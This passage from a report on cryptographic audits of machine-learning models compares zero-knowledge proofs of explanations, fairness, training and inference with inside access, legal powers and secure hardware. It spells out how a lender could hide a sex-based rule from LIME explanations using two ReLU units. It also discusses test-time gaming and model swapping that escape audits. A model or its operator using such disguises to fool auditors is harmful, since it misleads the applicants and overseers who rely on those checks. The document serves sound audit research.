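ExpProof can't help if the bank trained its model to give harmless-looking explanations for biased decisions. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can do this by adding a term to the training objective that favours innocuous explanations. The bank could then commit to this model and honestly prove that its explanations were computed as promised, but they would still mislead people.

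A disguise of this kind can be very simple. In ExpProof's algorithm, the bank adds a small random amount to every feature, including yes-or-no ones. If *s* is 1 for women and 0 for men, a woman's made-up neighbours have values of *s* between 0.8 and 1.2 when the samples are evenly spread. Now take the biased rule from the FairProof example, which approves anyone with *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5*s* ≥ 1, and replace *s* with

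*r*(*s*) = 5 max(0, *s* − 0.4) − 5 max(0, *s* − 0.6)

This needs only two ReLU units. Since *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1, all real applicants get the same decisions as before. The bank still approves a man with scores of (0.7, 0.6) and refuses a woman with the same scores. But *r* is 1 everywhere between 0.8 and 1.2, so sex makes no difference among the woman's made-up neighbours. LIME would give sex a coefficient of about zero, and the bank could prove that it ran LIME correctly.

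Bordt and colleagues point out that many explanation methods test a model on unrealistic inputs, where an owner can change the model's answers without affecting any real decision. They advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the explanations and test the model's decisions directly. In this example, asking for the decision on the same woman with *s* = 0 would expose the bias.

Yadav and colleagues reply that preventing such manipulation requires a proof of training, which they leave to others. They list three conditions for trusting an explanation: it must be faithful and stable, robust to realistic attacks, and verifiable while the model stays secret. ExpProof addresses only the third.

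Some recent work bears on faithfulness. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes provable bounds on SHAP values, another popular measure of how much each feature contributed to a decision. This removes the estimation error but does not keep the model secret. Other researchers verify a different kind of explanation, scores that trace a model's behaviour to its training examples. *ZK-Value* (2026) offers zero-knowledge proofs of these scores. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) requires the verifier to do some training runs of its own, which would not suit a bank's customers.

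### How far proofs of training have got

A proof of training shows that a committed model was trained on a committed dataset by a stated procedure. This is much harder than proving one decision, because training repeats a larger computation many times. Early versions covered little more than simple models such as logistic regression. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image network.

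For a bank, *ZKBoost* (2026) may be the most relevant advance. It provides proofs of training for XGBoost, a widely used method for building decision-tree models from tables of data, without revealing the dataset or the model. Proofs also exist for fine-tuning language models by adjusting only a small set of added weights. Xia and colleagues report that proving each training step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A thousand steps would take roughly one and a half to three days to prove.

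Liang and colleagues audit the finished model rather than its training. The owner commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test cases, and the owner proves the model's score on them. Proving the main operations for a 13-billion-parameter model takes 131 seconds. The score can be a difference between two groups, so an auditor who submitted matched male and female applicants would catch the disguised lending rule without knowing how the bank had produced it.

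*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training also reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. Here that would be useful, because it would expose any term in the training objective that rewards harmless-looking explanations. But the dataset would stay hidden, and a bank could create the same disguise by adding invented applicants to it, with values of *s* like 0.8 and 1.2. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fails if the trainer uses any record from outside an approved set. For a loan model, someone other than the bank would have to approve that set.

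## What a valid proof leaves open, and how it compares with other audits

Every proof described so far guarantees the result of a computation that someone has already specified. People must still decide what to measure, how to measure it and what result is good enough, and the proof can't show that those decisions were good ones.

### Choosing the question

FairProof's certificate depends on which features count as sensitive. Suppose the bank ignores sex and approves anyone for whom *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5*p* is at least 1, where *p* is 0 for people who live north of the river and 1 for those who live south of it. An applicant with scores (0.7, 0.6) gets a loan if they live north of the river but not if they live south of it.

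If sex is the only sensitive feature, *p* is an ordinary one, and the northern applicant's distance to the boundary is 0.3/√(1² + 1² + 0.5²) = 0.2. A certificate with that radius is valid because the two applicants are at distance 1 from each other, and it does not cover people so far apart. If *p* is also sensitive, no positive radius is valid. Where one ethnic group lives mostly south of the river, the decision to treat *p* as sensitive or ordinary largely determines whether the bank looks fair. A regulator would also have to decide whether a radius of 0.2 is large enough.

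Fairness has competing definitions, but there is no agreed formula for whether a language model is "safe" or "honest". A developer could prove something measurable, such as the share of correct answers on a test of truthfulness, but the proof would cover only the score. People could still disagree about whether the score measures honesty.

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues accept this limit in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025). They built ZKMLOps, a framework for running zero-knowledge audits as a routine part of operating machine learning systems, and use financial risk models as their example. The proofs cover narrow statements, such as that an approved model produced a given result from approved data. An auditor then decides whether that evidence satisfies the law.

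Before proving starts, an IT architect and a machine learning engineer write down the purpose of the audit, the stage of the model's life it covers, the item to audit and the proof method. Both would normally work for the organisation under audit, so a regulator would probably want a say in what they write.

### What a commitment does not cover

A commitment ties the bank to one set of weights only if someone checks outputs against it. A bank that proves its committed model is fair, then serves customers without proofs of inference, can use any model. Customers also need to know that they all hold the same commitment, which a public register could ensure. The proof covers only the model's output, not a loan officer's decision to overrule the model or a rule that the bank applies afterwards.

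An audit can mislead even when it examines the right weights. Scaramuzza and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software behaved differently during emissions tests than on the road. A commitment alone would not have exposed this, because the same software ran in both places. FairProof's measure is harder to game in this way than a score on selected cases, because it covers every possible applicant within the radius. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues reviewed nine cryptographic certification schemes in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026). They found six at least partly unreliable beyond the audit data, but did not count FairProof among them.

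### Proofs for large language models

Proofs of inference for language models became much faster during 2026. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models.

By the end of May, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) had used *DeepProve* to prove complete replies from two small language models, GPT-2 and Gemma 3, at 174 and 86 tokens (words or parts of words) per minute respectively. They describe earlier systems as covering only a single token or some parts of the computation. DeepProve saves work by checking the finished reply instead of repeating the steps the model took to write it. Splitting the work across several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens per minute, and checking a proof took 1 to 3.7 seconds.

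In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which a team from Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and StarkWare built. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

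- One H100, a high-end AI chip, proves about 110 tokens per second.
- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, once per model, and then serves roughly 16 million requests.
- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and checking it takes 17 to 21 seconds.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

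One ExpProof explanation might need 300 passes of 2,048 tokens, which would take about an hour and a half at 110 tokens per second.

FlashProve's code is public, which makes its figures easier to trust than those of Attestable, the commercial system. As of mid-August, Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders rerun its benchmarks, according to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a blog post by the IT firm noze. The FlashProve team also used the proof assistant Lean to prove that its protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. But the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

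Few companies would accept a 72-fold increase in computing for every reply. They could prove a random sample instead. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a scheme called IMMACULATE, in which the provider records every reply in a chain of hashes, so that it can't alter the record later, and proves only some of them. If FlashProve proved 1% of replies, the extra computing would fall from 72 times the ordinary amount to about 0.72 times. A provider that secretly used a cheaper model for 300 replies would escape detection with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

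Sampling does much less for one person who is refused once, since there is a 99% chance that nobody checks that decision. The alternative is to make a proof on request. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge auditing is the right tool for this, and making proofs on request fits Yadav's case well. A bank that gets a few hundred complaints a year could make a proof for each, even if each one takes a long time.

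### Why property proofs lag behind

None of these language-model systems proves that a model is fair. Proofs of a model's properties have reached very different sizes, depending on what the property covers:

| What the owner proves | Largest model tested, parameters | System |
|---|---|---|
| The decision stays the same for every input within a radius | 2.9 million | PANDA |
| Groups fare similarly across the decisions made | 42.5 million | OATH |
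| The model gets a stated score on an auditor's test cases | 13 billion (main operations only) | zkLLMPoT |
| One reply came from the committed model | 400 billion | FlashProve |

*OATH* (2024) concerns group fairness, so its auditor can work from the answers customers actually received, and the number of answers to check hardly grows with the number of customers. The customer-facing work takes 0.23 seconds. The largest model also requires an average of 9.7 seconds of work that the company can do later.

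Proving a benchmark score takes little more than proofs of inference. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, the owner fixes the secret weights, proves the model's output on each item in a public dataset, and packages the proofs into a certificate of the overall performance or fairness score. At FlashProve's speed, a benchmark of 1,000 questions with 1,000 tokens each would take about two and a half hours to prove on one chip. South's MIT thesis, *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (2025), includes this method in a broader plan that also covers proofs about where training data came from.

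FairProof makes a stronger kind of claim, about every input in a region, and faster proofs of inference don't make such claims practical to prove for language models. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, changing just one token gives about 100 million different prompts. Proving the model's answer to each of them at 110 tokens per second would take one chip about 29 years, and the result still wouldn't cover prompts with two changes. PANDA avoids checking inputs one by one, but its bounds were too loose to confirm most claims about even a small text classifier. It is also unclear how to define the distance between two prompts.

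### Inside access, legal powers and secure hardware

Supporters of inside access think auditors need to look for problems that nobody has defined yet. Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who has the weights can mount stronger attacks, study the model's internal workings and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. Documents and training data also let the auditor examine how the developer built the model.

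Two AI companies have moved in this direction. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

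The main argument for legal powers is that, unlike those arrangements, they don't depend on the company's consent. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A bank's own scoring model is not a general-purpose model, so these powers would not help the refused applicant.

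Lawmakers also have to choose what an audit checks. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position*, a child safety paper Yadav co-wrote, that narrow legal requirements can soon go out of date, while broad ones can lead to uneven enforcement. Zero-knowledge proofs work only with narrow requirements, but an inspector can apply a broad one, with some inconsistency.

With secure hardware, a chip measures the software as it loads, normally by hashing it, and signs the result with a key that the chip protects. An outsider compares the signed measurement with the expected one. The model then runs in an encrypted part of the machine. This takes far less compute than a zero-knowledge proof because nobody has to turn the model's computation into a proof. noze points out that this approach is already in commercial use, including in Google's Private AI Compute.

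Outsiders have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and how they manage their keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI of a workshop it co-hosted on verifying AI development, adds that current systems offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and don't usually suit the largest frontier models. noze notes that NVIDIA explicitly excludes such attacks from the threats its H100 chips guard against. Cloud customers usually worry about an outsider breaking into the machine, but physical attacks are a greater concern in an audit because the party suspected of cheating may own the machine and have months alone with it.

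| Method | Whom outsiders must trust | What leaks | Main cost | Can it find unexpected faults? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whoever chose the statement, and the proof software | The proved result, and possibly more of the model as results accumulate | Computing | Rarely |
| Inside access | The auditors, and the owner to show them everything | Secrets, to a few people under contract | Expert time | Yes |
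| Legal powers | The regulator or its chosen auditors | Whatever the law lets them demand | Expert time and enforcement | Yes, with enough access and skill |
| Secure hardware | The chip maker, and whoever guards the machine | Little, unless an attack succeeds | Special equipment | Not by itself |

The last column matters for cases like the disguised lending rule, which ExpProof can't expose. An auditor reading the weights of such a small model could notice two units that respond only to sex and ask what they are for. Reading weights is much harder in a large network, but an auditor inside the company can also question staff and follow up on odd results.

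An auditor's inside access helps the applicant less, because the applicant can't check the auditor's published opinion of the model or confirm that the audited model made the decision. Pogorelec notes that model swapping is a problem for outside evaluators too.

Proofs of inference would solve it. An auditor with inside access could examine the model and sign the commitment to its weights. The company could then prove, when asked, that a decision came from that model. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this use as technically tractable and commercially useful. This is a smaller role than Yadav proposes, because the proof supports a third-party audit instead of replacing it. But this approach could work now for models far too large for FairProof, and it leaves the search for unexpected faults to people.

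### Yadav's position on the alternatives

Yadav does not appear to have taken a public position on secure hardware, the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, or the EU and Illinois laws. The 2025 research statement and the *FairProof* slides both cite Casper and colleagues on the faults of query audits, and the slides raise the question of whether black-box auditing is possible. Neither discusses the inside access that Casper and colleagues recommend.

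The child safety paper comes closest to endorsing other methods. Kale and colleagues explain that developers can't test image models for child abuse material in the usual way, because US law forbids generating it even for a test. They want policymakers to let vetted institutions run secure, limited evaluations, and they advise AI providers to bring in outside teams before release. They also want regulators to require risk assessments, and they warn that companies may lack an incentive to give researchers access. Their recommendations don't include zero-knowledge proofs.

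Yadav is the seventh of eight authors on this paper, and it addresses a different problem, so it doesn't show a change of mind about banks. Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, whose weights anyone can download, so proving facts about secret weights would do little to stop it. Yadav's home page now lists AI risks, the safety of AI agents and ways to make AI systems smarter as current interests, but not cryptography.
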